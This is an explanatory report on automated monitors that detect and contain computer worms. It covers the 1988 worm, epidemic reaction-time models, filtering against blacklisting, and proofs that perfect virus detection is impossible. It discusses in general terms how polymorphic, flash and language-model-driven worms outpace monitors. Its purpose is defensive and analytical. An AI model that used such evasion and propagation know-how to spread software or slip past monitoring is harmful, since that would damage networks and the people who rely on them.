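# Monitoring Systems as a Defence against Self-Propagating Software

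## What is self-propagating software, and what does a monitor do about it?

Self-propagating software, usually called a worm, copies itself from one computer to another over a network without a person's help. Each copy can make more copies, so an outbreak can grow faster than people can respond. Since the early 1980s, researchers have therefore tried to automate part of the defence with a monitor, a system that watches machines or network traffic for spreading software and tries to stop it or raises an alarm.

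### The Xerox PARC worms

The first programs called "worms" were meant to be useful. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe their experiments at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many sat idle at night. They wanted to use the idle machines as one large computer. They borrowed the name from the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

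A PARC worm consisted of segments, each running on a separate machine. To add a segment, an existing one sent a packet to another machine to check whether it was idle. If the machine replied that it was, the segment sent a request to restart over the network and supplied a copy of its own program for the machine to load. If a segment stopped responding, the remaining ones added a replacement. The worms did not break into machines. Nobody could force an Alto to restart from the network, so a machine joined only by accepting the request. The worms also contained no code for writing to a local disk, which reassured colleagues who had left a disk in the drive.

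Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight as a test and found dozens of machines dead the next morning. When someone restarted one, the worm took it over almost at once, loaded its program and crashed it again. The worm was then still short of a segment, so it kept probing for machines. Shoch and Hupp could only guess at the cause. A copy of the program may have been corrupted on its way between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly. The building was large, nothing showed which machines still held a live segment, and some of the machines that might have held one were in locked rooms.

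They had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate control program to send a special packet that ordered every segment to halt, whatever else it was doing. The worm stopped everywhere, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

Worms at PARC could also grow without any corruption. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone unplugs the repeater in the middle. Each segment treats the other as dead and recruits a new partner, so when the repeater is reconnected there are two worms instead of one. Partly in response to such cases, the researchers wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the local network, logged the state of each segment, and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past set limits. The Reaper was a forerunner of sorts. It moved through the Arpanet (the network from which the Internet grew), looking for copies of the Creeper,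 a self-copying demonstration program, and logging them out.

The worm watcher, an early automatic monitor, had a fairly easy task because its makers had also written the worms. They knew what the worms' packets looked like and had put a stop command in every copy. A monitor dealing with a worm written by someone else starts without these advantages.

### Worms, viruses and the machines they can infect

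People often use "worm" and "virus" interchangeably. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, distinguishes them by how they spread. A worm runs on its own and passes a complete working copy of itself to other machines, while a virus adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does. A virus therefore usually needs someone to act, such as by opening a file. However, Souppaya and Scarfone, in a 2013 guide to malicious software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that most attacks now mix methods, and they advise organisations not to spend much effort on classifying them. The distinction still matters for speed, because a program that has to wait for someone to open a file can spread only as fast as people open it.

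The Internet worm of November 1988 was the first large outbreak, and Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, calls it the first major attack on computer systems across a whole network. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something on a machine that its owner never intended. One vulnerability the worm used was in "finger", a service that gave out names and telephone extensions. The program set aside 512 bytes of memory for an incoming request but never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the overflow gave it control of the machine. An exploit is input or code that takes advantage of a flaw, in this case the overlong request. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, here by adding the missing length check.

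The vulnerable population, written N, is the set of machines that a worm can infect. It is usually much smaller than the network. The 1988 worm could infect only two makes of computer, the Sun 3 and the VAX, running Berkeley-derived versions of Unix. Machines at the University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in twelve hours, none of which succeeded. The worm also got in through weak passwords, which a patch does little to fix, and through a feature that let machines trust each other without a password.

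Nobody knows how many machines the worm reached. In *Computer Security*, a US General Accounting Office report, Hoy, Brewer and colleagues (1989) traced the often-repeated figure of 6,000 to an estimate that 10 per cent of machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were infected. Somebody then applied that percentage to the roughly 60,000 machines on the Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that the number was between 1,000 and 3,000.

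### Deliberate releases and escapes

"Runaway" software includes worms that criminals release to spread, as well as programs like the PARC worm, which escaped its creators' control and crashed machines they never meant to harm. The 1988 worm had elements of both. Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released it on purpose to demonstrate how poor network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction. But he designed it to take up little computer time and escape notice, and to check whether a machine already had a copy before copying itself there.

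Morris worried that administrators would defeat the check by making their machines falsely answer "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often the check would run. Copies piled up on the same machines until many of them crashed or froze.

When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. Morris had not built in a command like the single packet that ended the trouble at PARC, so the instructions had to reach human readers over the network. The worm had clogged it so badly that the message arrived too late to help.

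A monitor has to treat accidental and hostile worms alike at first, because both show up as copies appearing on machine after machine, and it has to stop them before its operators can learn who wrote them or why. Intention does affect the help available. The maker of an escaped program may supply a stop command or at least an explanation, whereas a hostile author will probably have tried to make the worm hard to find.

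### Five steps and a clock

A monitor's work, from the first infection to an effective block, falls into five steps:

1. Observe: collect data on what machines and traffic are doing.
2. Recognise: decide that some of this activity is a spreading worm and not, say, an unusually busy evening.
3. Work out what to block: find a description of the worm, or of the machines carrying it, that is precise enough to stop the spread and leave other traffic alone.
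4. Distribute the answer: send that description to every machine or network device that will enforce it.
5. Act: switch the block on.

Many security products cover only the beginning of this list. *Worm Epidemics in High-Speed Networks* (Chen and Robert, 2004) explains that an intrusion detection system collects data, sorts activity into normal and suspicious, and then usually just sends an alarm to an administrator, who has to do the rest. Chen and Robert contrast this with a "digital immune system" that IBM proposed in 1991, which would detect a new worm or virus, report it to a central analysis centre, automatically generate a description of it and send that to all users. Such a system depends on every part working, which Chen and Robert thought difficult to guarantee in practice.

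The reaction time, R, is the sum of the durations of the five steps:

R = t(observe) + t(recognise) + t(work out) + t(distribute) + t(act)

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) divides the work more coarsely into detecting the malicious activity, spreading the information to all participants in the defence, and activating the block. Its simulations measure time from when a machine becomes infected. This is stricter than timing a monitor from its first alarm, because it includes the time before anyone notices the infection.

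In 1988 people carried out all five steps by hand, and Spafford's chronology shows how long they took. The worm was running by about 5 or 6 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November. It entered a gateway machine at Berkeley at 10:04 p.m., and two people there soon noticed an unusual load. By 11:40 p.m. researchers at Berkeley had identified two of its routes of attack. They mailed out a first patch at 5:54 the next morning, nearly eight hours after the worm entered the gateway.

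After that, the answer was slow to reach other sites. Spafford, at Purdue University, could not read his mail at 7:30 a.m. because the worm had overloaded the machines. He read the Berkeley warning at 8:18 and forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, but his message did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. Another Berkeley researcher had worked out the finger attack by 8:07 a.m., but his note to colleagues went unread for more than twelve hours. Purdue staff meanwhile found that machines with the first patch had been reinfected, because the patch closed only one of the openings. Patches for both software flaws were sent at 7:19 p.m., but they were corrupted in transit and did not reach many sites until the following day.

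In 1988, experts took some hours to work out how the worm got in. Telling everyone took most of a day, and the experts had little control over that step. A monitor that automated only the analysis would therefore have helped less than its designers might have hoped.

### Prevention, treatment and containment

Moore and colleagues borrow three terms from public health to describe ways of fighting a worm. Prevention reduces the number of vulnerable machines before an outbreak, through better-written software or a greater variety of it, so that a single flaw exposes fewer machines. Treatment removes the worm from infected machines and patches the flaw it uses. Containment blocks traffic between infected and uninfected machines, as quarantine does with people. It doesn't repair any machines, but it gives time for treatment.

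Prevention is limited because software keeps arriving with new flaws. For Moore and colleagues, the difficulty with treatment was time. People usually took days to design, write and test a patch, and owners then had to install it. After the Code-Red worm of 2001, it took sixteen days to eliminate the flaw from most of the affected machines. The estimate of days to write a patch dates from 2003 and concerns human programmers. Faster programming does not remove the causes of delay in installing patches. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022) lists several, including the need to wait for a scheduled shutdown, to test the patch alongside other software, or, where human safety is at stake, to repeat a lengthy certification.

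Containment looked the easiest of the three to automate, for two reasons. First, a monitor can block a worm if it can detect that something is spreading and distinguish it from other traffic, which is much easier than finding the flaw the worm exploits, let alone writing a correct repair. Second, a firewall or an Internet provider's router can do the blocking, protecting many machines whose owners have installed nothing. An automatic patching service would need permission to change software on computers belonging to hundreds of thousands of organisations, and in 2003 Moore and colleagues saw no sign of the trust this would require.

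A contained worm is still on the machine. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that it may go on damaging that machine, and that some malicious programs are written to do extra harm, such as overwriting the disk, when they lose their connection. Containment can also hinder repair. In 1988, many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the Internet, which worked in the short run but, as Hoy and colleagues point out, made it harder for news of the fixes to reach them.

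### Two ways of blocking

A monitor that has detected a worm can block traffic by sender or by content. Blocking by sender, called address blacklisting, means dropping all traffic from machines known to be infected. Each newly infected machine needs its own entry on the list, so the monitor has to repeat its steps for every infection, but it doesn't need a description of the worm's content.

Content filtering means dropping any traffic that matches a description of the worm, whichever machine sent it. An email server does this if it discards every message with the subject line "ILOVEYOU", which the Lovebug's emails carried in 2000. The subject line here is the signature, the pattern a monitor uses to recognise a particular worm. As long as the worm keeps the same form, one signature can block it from any number of infected machines, which is a large advantage over blacklisting addresses.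 Moore and colleagues note that if every copy looked different, each could need its own signature, and content filtering would do no better than blacklisting. An adaptive worm, which uses a language model to choose and write its attack on each target, is less likely to keep the same form.

Both methods can produce false positives, which are alarms or blocks triggered by harmless activity. For example, the server might throw away a real love letter with that subject line. A mistaken blacklist entry can do more harm, because it cuts a healthy machine off from everyone who uses the list. As Chen and Robert explain, a signature that is too broad catches innocent traffic, and one that is too narrow lets some attacks through. Spending more time on the third step may produce a better signature, but the worm keeps spreading while the monitor or an analyst refines it.

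Chen and Robert expected faster networks to cut the time for a response to seconds, far too little for people working by hand. The central question about any monitor is therefore whether it can observe and recognise a worm, work out what to block, distribute that information and act on it before the worm has reached most of the machines it can infect.

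## How quickly must a monitor react?

The time a monitor has to react depends on how fast the worm finds new victims. Researchers estimate the time available with a model from the study of infectious disease. The model's only inputs are the size of the vulnerable population, the rate at which infected machines reach vulnerable ones, and the number of machines infected at the start.

### The susceptible-infected model

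Suppose that a worm can infect N machines, of which I already carry it and S do not. Each infected machine reaches β vulnerable machines per unit of time, picking them at random, and a fraction S/N of those are still uninfected. Multiplying by the number of infected machines gives the rate of new infections:

dI/dt = βIS/N

Writing i for the infected fraction I/N turns this into

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

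This is the susceptible-infected model. Machines in it never recover, which is reasonable for an outbreak that lasts hours when repair takes days. Starting from one infected machine, the solution is

i(t) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βt))

Early on, almost every vulnerable machine is uninfected, so 1 − i is close to 1 and the number of infected machines grows as e^(βt), doubling every ln 2/β. Later, growth slows because the worm mostly hits machines that already carry it. The worm has infected half of the population after about ln(N)/β.

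The contact rate β depends on how the worm looks for victims, and the simplest way is to guess addresses. Moore and colleagues assume an Internet with 2^32 addresses (about 4.3 billion, the most that the older and still common numbering scheme allows). A random guess then hits a vulnerable machine with probability N/2^32, and a machine that sends r probes per second has a contact rate of

β = rN/2^32

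For a worm like Code-Red, the model assumes 360,000 vulnerable machines (N) and 10 guesses per second from each infected machine (r). About one guess in 12,000 reaches a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find one, and the outbreak doubles every 14 minutes. In the model, the worm has infected 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 2.7 hours and 99 per cent three hours later.

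*Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) gives the same equation with the size of the address space as a variable, so it also applies to other networks. On a company network with 65,536 addresses and 1,000 vulnerable machines, a worm sending ten random probes a second would find a vulnerable machine every 6.6 seconds. The newer IPv6 scheme has 2^128 addresses, so random guessing would practically never find one, and a worm would have to learn its targets' addresses in some other way.

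### Two time budgets

If a monitor blacklists each infected machine a time R after infection, that machine has reached βR vulnerable machines by then. When βR is less than 1, each infection causes fewer than one further infection on average, and the outbreak dies out. The budget for blacklisting is therefore

R < 1/β

Reacting well within this limit keeps outbreaks smaller. One initial infection, or seed, leads to an average total of 1/(1 − βR) infections, including itself. This average is two if the monitor reacts in half of the permitted time and ten if it takes nine-tenths of it.

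*Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) describes the same threshold in an older epidemic model, in which infected machines drop out at a constant rate. Infections can rise only while the number of uninfected machines exceeds N/(βR), where R is the average time a machine spreads the worm before it drops out. When βR is below 1, this critical value is larger than the whole population N, so a major outbreak cannot start.

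Under content filtering, an unchanging worm spreads freely until the filter switches on and then stops everywhere at once. The budget therefore depends on how much infection the defenders will tolerate. Calling the tolerated fraction f, setting i(R) = f and solving for R gives

R < (1/β) ln(f(N − 1)/(1 − f)), or about ln(fN)/β when f is small

Here fN is the number of machines that the defenders are prepared to lose. For 1 per cent of 360,000 machines, fN is 3,600 and its natural logarithm is 8.2, so a filter can take 8.2 times as long to react as a blacklist.

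For a worm that guesses addresses, ten times as many vulnerable machines make every guess ten times as likely to hit. This raises β tenfold and cuts the filtering budget for the Code-Red-like worm from 2.7 hours to 21 minutes. If β stayed fixed, the larger population would add only 2.3/β to the budget. Starting from s infected machines instead of one shortens the budget by ln(s)/β. Ten machines take 46 minutes off the original 2.7-hour budget, and 3,600 reduce it to zero.

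The following table gives both budgets for several worms, assuming the filter may lose 1 per cent of the vulnerable population. Each row describes an average outbreak that starts from one seed.

| Worm | Doubling time | Blacklisting budget | Filtering budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 360,000, 10 probes per second | 14 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| N = 360,000, 100 probes per second | 83 seconds | 2 minutes | 16 minutes |
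| N = 360,000, 1,000 probes per second | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Slammer: N = 75,000, observed doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Company network: 1,000 vulnerable machines among 65,536 addresses, 10 probes per second | 4.5 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 15 seconds |

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, was the fastest of the real worms discussed here. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted at least 75,000 victims and explained that each copy sent out probes without waiting for replies. *Worm Epidemics in High-Speed Networks* reports that the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute.

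Measured probe rates give a similar figure. Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, found that 46 machines infected with Slammer sent an average of 4,700 packets per second. With that rate, the formula for β gives a doubling time of 8.4 seconds. The match is partly luck, since the machines were at just two sites, both probably better connected than most. Staniford and colleagues also call the 8.5 seconds a "time constant", which normally means the time in which infections multiply by 2.7, not 2. On that reading, the budgets would shrink to 8.5 and 56 seconds.

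The simulated Code-Red worm, however, was probably faster than the real one. *Worm Epidemics in High-Speed Networks* gives a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code-Red, which would lengthen the budgets to 53 minutes and 7.3 hours.

### Simulating a quarantine of the whole Internet

These budgets are for the average outbreak, but a worm that happens to find vulnerable machines early can spread much faster. Moore and colleagues therefore simulated at least 100 outbreaks for each setting and judged a defence by the 95th percentile, the level of infection that 95 outbreaks in 100 did not exceed. With no defence, the Code-Red-like worm infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines within four hours on average, and the 95th percentile was 80 per cent.

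In the first set of simulations, every uninfected machine took part in the defence. When the worm infected a machine at time t, all the others learned of it at time t + R. From then on, they ignored that machine's probes under blacklisting, or all of the worm's probes under filtering. The researchers counted infections after 24 hours, which they considered a fair lower bound on the time specialists would need to develop and deploy a treatment. They called a defence completely effective if it held the worm to 1 per cent of the vulnerable population.

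Blacklisting met this standard when R was under 20 minutes, which is almost exactly 1/β. Infections increased sharply as R rose from 20 to 30 minutes, and with a reaction time of two hours or more the worm reached every vulnerable machine within the day. Filtering met the standard when R was under two hours. That is less than the 2.7 hours the average-case formula allows, because the defence also had to handle outbreaks that spread unusually fast at first. A worm that makes three times as many early infections as the average one reaches every later level of infection ln(3)/β sooner, or about 22 minutes here.

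Moore and colleagues overstate the danger when they add that, given unlimited time, any blacklisting delay over 20 minutes would let the worm infect the whole vulnerable population. As the worm infects machines, the number still vulnerable falls below the critical value that Zou and colleagues describe, and the outbreak ends with some machines uninfected. In standard epidemic theory, the fraction z that the worm eventually infects satisfies z = 1 − e^(−βRz). This gives just under 60 per cent for a 30-minute delay, which is only ten minutes over the threshold, and more than 99 per cent for a two-hour delay.

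The time available for blacklisting or filtering is inversely proportional to the worm's probe rate. To limit a worm that sends 100 probes per second to 10 per cent of the population, blacklisting had to begin within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 minutes. The paper later gives the same 18 minutes for a 1 per cent limit, but 10 per cent is probably right. A slide from the Internet measurement group CAIDA gives three hours for filtering to limit a worm that sends 10 probes per second to 10 per cent, and a worm ten times as fast would leave a tenth of that time, or 18 minutes.

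A filter had only two minutes to react to a worm sending 1,000 probes per second. Moore and colleagues concluded that any system would have to detect and block worms within one to two minutes, even if every machine on the Internet took part.

### When only some networks take part

For a more realistic test, Moore and colleagues built a model of the Internet from a routing table recorded on the day Code-Red v2 started to spread. The model contained 11,582 networks, each under a single administration. They assigned 338,652 of the machines that the real worm had infected to their actual networks, and assumed that traffic took the shortest route.

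They then compared two ways of deploying content filters. In one, a share of customer networks, such as those of companies, filtered traffic at their own borders. In the other, the largest Internet providers filtered all the traffic they carried, including traffic passing between other networks. With a two-hour reaction time, the 10-probe worm still reached more than 25 per cent of vulnerable machines when three-quarters of customer networks used filters. Filtering by the 20 largest providers kept it to a minority of machines, and filtering by the 40 largest kept it below 5 per cent.

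The providers did better because so much traffic passes through them. The ten largest could block 88 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines, while three-quarters of all customer networks together could block 75 per cent.

No reaction time was short enough to contain faster worms. When the 100 largest providers filtered traffic, they covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks. A worm sending 100 probes a second still reached 18 per cent of vulnerable machines within 24 hours, even when the filters switched on in under a second. Nearly all of that spread must have come from a day of growth along the few paths left open. Moore and colleagues explain that such a worm infects enough machines before the filters start to keep spreading along those paths, but this head start cannot matter much when the reaction takes less than a second. In that time a single infected machine sends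 fewer than 100 probes, with less than a 1 per cent chance that any of them hits.

As a rough estimate, if filters block a fraction c of paths, evenly spread, the worm keeps growing with a contact rate of (1 − c)β. For the 100-probe worm, β is about 28 per hour, so with 0.3 per cent of paths open, infections would multiply only about eightfold in a day. However, the 99.7 per cent figure is for paths between pairs of networks, and some networks hold many more vulnerable machines than others. The 100 providers covered 98.9 per cent of paths between pairs of vulnerable machines. With the other 1.1 per cent open, infections would multiply about 1,800-fold in a day.

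Even that would reach only half a per cent of the population from one seed, so the open paths were probably clustered. Two machines in the same network, for example, can presumably reach each other without crossing a provider's filter. In a network with 5 per cent of all vulnerable machines, the 100-probe worm would have an internal contact rate of 1.4 per hour. It could infect half of those machines in about seven hours and then use them to look for openings elsewhere.

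By filtering traffic, the 100 largest providers could hold a worm to 1 per cent only if it sent no more than about 30 probes per second. When half of the customer networks (more than 5,000) filtered instead, the limit was 2 probes per second. A defence against fast worms therefore has to cover nearly every path as well as react quickly, and improving the monitor would not get that many providers to cooperate.

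### A worm that changes with every copy

A polymorphic worm regularly changes its own content. In the extreme case that Moore and colleagues mention, every copy needs its own signature, and the time limit for filtering falls from ln(fN)/β to 1/β, the same as for blacklisting. The limit drops from 2.7 hours to 20 minutes for the Code-Red-like worm, and from 81 seconds to 12 for Slammer.

Less thorough changes do less harm. If each new copy has a 1 per cent chance of escaping the signature, the effect is the same as leaving 1 per cent of paths open, so the worm continues to spread with a contact rate of β/100. The Code-Red-like worm would then double about every 23 hours, which leaves people time to write a better signature. A worm as fast as Slammer would double every 14 minutes.

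### Worms that carry a list of targets

A worm that guesses addresses wastes nearly all of its probes. A flash worm avoids this waste by carrying a list of machines the attacker already knows are vulnerable. Staniford and colleagues had suggested earlier that a flash worm could infect a million machines in under 30 seconds, but by 2004 they thought it would need far less time.

In simulations based on measured Internet delays and the sending rates of real worms, a worm small enough to fit in a single packet reached 95 per cent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds, and 99 per cent in 1.2 seconds. A worm that had to set up a connection with each target took 1.3 seconds to reach 95 per cent. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, calculated that careful scheduling could make such worms nearly twice as fast in a problem with a million machines, and five times as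 fast in a smaller one for which more detailed data on delays were available.

These worms have almost no searching to do, so the formula for random guessing does not apply to them. Their speed depends mainly on how fast machines can send packets and how long the packets take to arrive. A packet in the study took 103 milliseconds on average to cross the Internet, so sending a report to a central monitor and getting an answer back would use about 200 of the 510 milliseconds, not counting time for analysis.

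Staniford and colleagues expected that a monitor would have to combine evidence from several sites to recognise a flash worm, and that the worm would finish spreading before the monitor could do so. A decoy machine might detect the worm early, but they doubted that its warning could take effect across the network within a second. One solution was for the network to hold back suspicious traffic until the monitor had finished analysing it. They thought defenders' best hope was to keep attackers from obtaining the list of vulnerable machines.

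Nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild at the time. The attacker also has to build the list in advance, and the list becomes less accurate as people move, replace and patch their machines.

### Races between worms and alerts

In their first simulations, Moore and colleagues assumed that everyone received a warning or patch at the same moment. In practice, warnings and patches take time to spread, and their speed depends on who passes them on.

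Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, compare two ways of distributing a patch that both protects machines and removes the worm. In the first, a fixed number of servers hand out the patch, so the number of patched machines grows linearly while the worm spreads exponentially. Their example is a Code-Red-like worm with a contact rate of 1.8 per hour. Even if each server can deliver 300 patches in the time an infected machine takes to infect one other, the worm reaches 200,000 machines in roughly seven hours, and removing it takes about 25 hours.

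The alternative is for every patched machine to pass the patch on, so that the patch spreads exponentially too. Let γ be the ratio of the patch's growth rate to the worm's. The patch reaches all N machines after about ln(N)/(γβ). In that time, a worm growing as e^(βt) reaches about

N^(1/γ)

machines. If the patch spreads twice as fast as the worm, this comes to 600 machines out of 360,000. Shakkottai and Srikant put the peak at around 1,000, with the whole outbreak over in about five hours. If the patch is no faster than the worm, a substantial share of the population becomes infected. Small improvements matter a great deal just above γ = 1, and slowing the worm helps as much as speeding up the patch.

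Their calculation starts when the patch is ready and few machines are infected. If the monitor first needs a time D to detect the worm and prepare an answer, the worm multiplies by e^(βD) in the meantime. Keeping the final number below fN then requires roughly

D < (ln(fN) − ln(N)/γ)/β

For the 10-probe worm in the table, with a 1 per cent limit and γ = 2, D must be under 36 minutes. Distribution takes the remaining two hours or so of the filtering budget. For Slammer, the monitor would have about 12 seconds to detect the worm and prepare the patch, and the patch would have to spread twice as fast as Slammer did.

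Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, studied a system in which dedicated servers pass alerts among themselves, and each alerted server filters worm traffic and supplies patches to the machines in its part of the network. They found that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate.

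A simplified case shows where the exponential comes from. If alerts reach every server instantly and machines then collect patches at a rate μ, the unpatched share falls as e^(−μt). The worm's growth rate therefore falls from β to βe^(−μt). Integrating this rate over the whole outbreak gives β/μ, so one seed grows to about e^(β/μ) infected machines. To keep this below fN, the average time to patch a machine, 1/μ, must be less than ln(fN)/β, which is the same limit as for a content filter. Machines that check for updates once a day wait 12 hours on average, which is far too long even for the Code-Red-like worm.

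Vojnovic and Ganesh judged automatic patching feasible as long as something keeps the worm's scanning rate within reasonable limits. The required patch rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of servers, so a large system needs to patch only a little faster than a small one. *On the race of worms, alerts, and patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2008) puts more emphasis on the time pressure. Patching must be very fast even against worms that guess addresses at random, and the time allowed has to cover checking and installing each patch as well as sending it.

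*Worm Versus Alert* treats the race between a worm and the alerts about it as a game in which a small, random share of machines are detectors. When the worm reaches a detector, the detector starts to warn other machines. The worm infects any ordinary machine it reaches before an alert does, and infected machines ignore alerts.

In *Analysis of the Worm Detection problem*, Aspnes, Saia and colleagues model a race between a worm and the alerts about it. The worm can attack any machine, but an alert can travel only between machines that have agreed in advance to accept alerts from each other. They prove that, despite this disadvantage, alerts can limit the worm so that the infected share of the network shrinks towards zero as the network gets larger. This holds even if the worm infects about ln(n) of the n machines before any detector responds, which is about 14 machines in a network of a million.

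The proof assumes that the worm less than doubles in each round and that the alerts multiply by twice the worm's factor. The links that carry alerts must also branch widely enough that, if each alerted machine warns all its neighbours, any group of machines up to a certain size has at least four times as many neighbours outside the group as members. Otherwise the alerts keep going to machines that have already received them. The worm may have a map of the whole network, but the result depends on it being unable to identify the detectors.

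### What random-contact models leave out

The simple model leaves out congestion, which slowed Slammer considerably. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the model predicts that Slammer would infect 90 per cent of vulnerable machines in under three minutes, but the real worm took about ten. *Worm Epidemics in High-Speed Networks* reports that its scanning peaked after three minutes at 55 million probes per second. Divided among 75,000 machines, that is about 730 each, compared with a reported average of 4,000 for a machine sending at full speed. The worm's own traffic had filled the links it needed to spread. Congestion does not lengthen the budgets much, however, because they run out in the first minute or so, before it becomes severe.

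A single value of β also leaves out differences between machines. Some machines infected with Slammer sent 26,000 probes per second, enough to find a vulnerable machine about every two seconds. A blacklist that took 12 seconds to block an infected machine would stop a typical one at about the time it found its first victim, but the fastest machines would have found five.

Many worms also scan nearby addresses more often than distant ones. Code Red II, which appeared two weeks after the main Code-Red outbreak, chose a completely random address only one time in eight and otherwise tried addresses in the same ranges as its host. Moore and colleagues suggest representing this with a larger β. That may work for the Internet as a whole, but it is little help in predicting the spread within a particular company, where the worm might find a dense group of vulnerable machines and infect them in seconds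 while the global outbreak takes hours.

More elaborate models include delays, discrete time steps and the layout of the network. In lecture slides, Savage, one of the researchers behind the 2003 simulations, argues that the most important factors are still how often a worm attempts an infection and how likely each attempt is to succeed. Defenders can estimate both for a worm that guesses addresses, using its probe rate and the number of vulnerable machines. The speed of an email worm depends partly on people's habits, and defenders may have to estimate β from the outbreak as it grows.

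## Can a program always tell whether another program will spread?

If a monitor could examine every program before it ran and correctly refuse the ones that would spread, it would never have to contain a worm that was already spreading. Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that nobody can build a detector that is right about every program. The proof is short, and it doesn't rule out detectors that are useful but imperfect.

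### A program that does the opposite

Cohen's argument also appears in *Computer Viruses* (1987), which defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. Cohen did not count worms as viruses, but the argument applies equally to them, so "spread" here covers both.

Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given the code of any program, D always finishes, returning "yes" if the program will spread and "no" if it will not. An attacker can then write a program P that contains a copy of D and runs it on P's own code:

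if D(P) = "no", spread; otherwise, stop

If D returns "yes", P stops without spreading, so D was wrong. If D returns "no", P spreads, so D was wrong again. If D never returns an answer, it has failed to classify P. The only assumption was that D is perfect, so no perfect detector exists.

A second detector could still flag P correctly, for example by looking for a copy of D inside it. But an attacker could then write another program that does the opposite of what the second detector predicts. Every detector fails on some program, and fixing that failure produces a new detector that fails on a different program.

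### The link to the halting problem

Cohen's proof closely follows Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s about the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Turing showed that no program can answer this correctly in every case, which makes the problem "undecidable".

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) shows that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Any program Q can be wrapped so that it cannot spread by itself, for instance by redirecting everything it writes to temporary files. A virus can then be added that starts when Q finishes. The combined program spreads if Q halts and does nothing harmful if Q runs for ever, so a detector that could always classify it correctly would also determine whether Q halts.

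The difficulty thus also affects programs that do not run the detector on themselves. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, and there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. If the forbidden action is to release a worm, a detector can be sure whether this "Goldbach worm" will spread only if somebody settles the conjecture.

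Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps without halting, it has repeated a state and will loop for ever. But even for the 16-kilobyte computer in Evans's example, the number of states has 39,457 digits (Evans mistakenly gives 81).

Asking only whether a program will misbehave within its first T steps helps a little, since running it in isolation for T steps will show this. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both always right and much faster than this on every program, because a program could run the faster checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what it predicts.

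### A virus that defeats every exact detector

Cohen's theorem leaves open whether analysts could always write an exact detector for a particular virus once they had a sample. They can for many viruses. Cohen's own example began with the line "1234567", and a detector only had to look for that. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, describe a virus for which no exact detector exists, even when analysts understand it completely.

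Each copy of the virus W contains a test. If the test returns "true", the copy exits. Otherwise it spreads, replacing the test with a random program in the next copy. In the simplest version the test always returns "false", so it spreads.

Suppose someone writes a detector C for W. Since the replacement is random, it could be C, applied to the program that contains it. If C returns "true", the program exits and is not a copy of W. If C returns "false", the program spreads and is a copy of W. Chess and White thus showed that there is a single virus that every detector gets wrong, a stronger result than Cohen's earlier proof that every detector gets some virus wrong.

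They also tried a looser definition of detection, under which a detector for W may raise an alarm at a program that carries some other virus, but must still catch every copy of W and raise no alarm at virus-free programs. C still fails under this definition, because the program it misclassifies carries either W or no virus.

Chess and White thought the practical effect was small. A detector could flag every program with W's general outline, whatever test it contained. That would catch every copy, and the only false positives would be programs almost identical to W that exit or get stuck before spreading, which no user would mind losing. They suggest that a practical detector should catch every copy that can spread while flagging very few of the innocent programs that exist on somebody's computer.

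### When exact recognition takes too long

Spinellis (2003) studied a problem closer to the work of a commercial virus scanner. The virus and the type of machine are already known, the virus has a limited length, and the scanner only has to determine whether a given program is a mutated form of that virus. Spinellis showed that a scanner that is always right cannot also be fast in every case unless there is a fast method for solving satisfiability, a famously hard problem.

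Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any setting of N true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. The obvious method is to try all 2^N settings, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. No known method solves the problem for every formula in time that is at most a fixed power of the formula's length.

Spinellis built a virus that does the search as it reproduces. It carries a formula, a counter and a flag. Each new copy tests the setting that the counter represents, raises the flag if the formula is true, and adds one to the counter. The formula "(x0 or x1) and not x0" has four settings. The third makes it true, so the copy produced after all four tests has its flag up.

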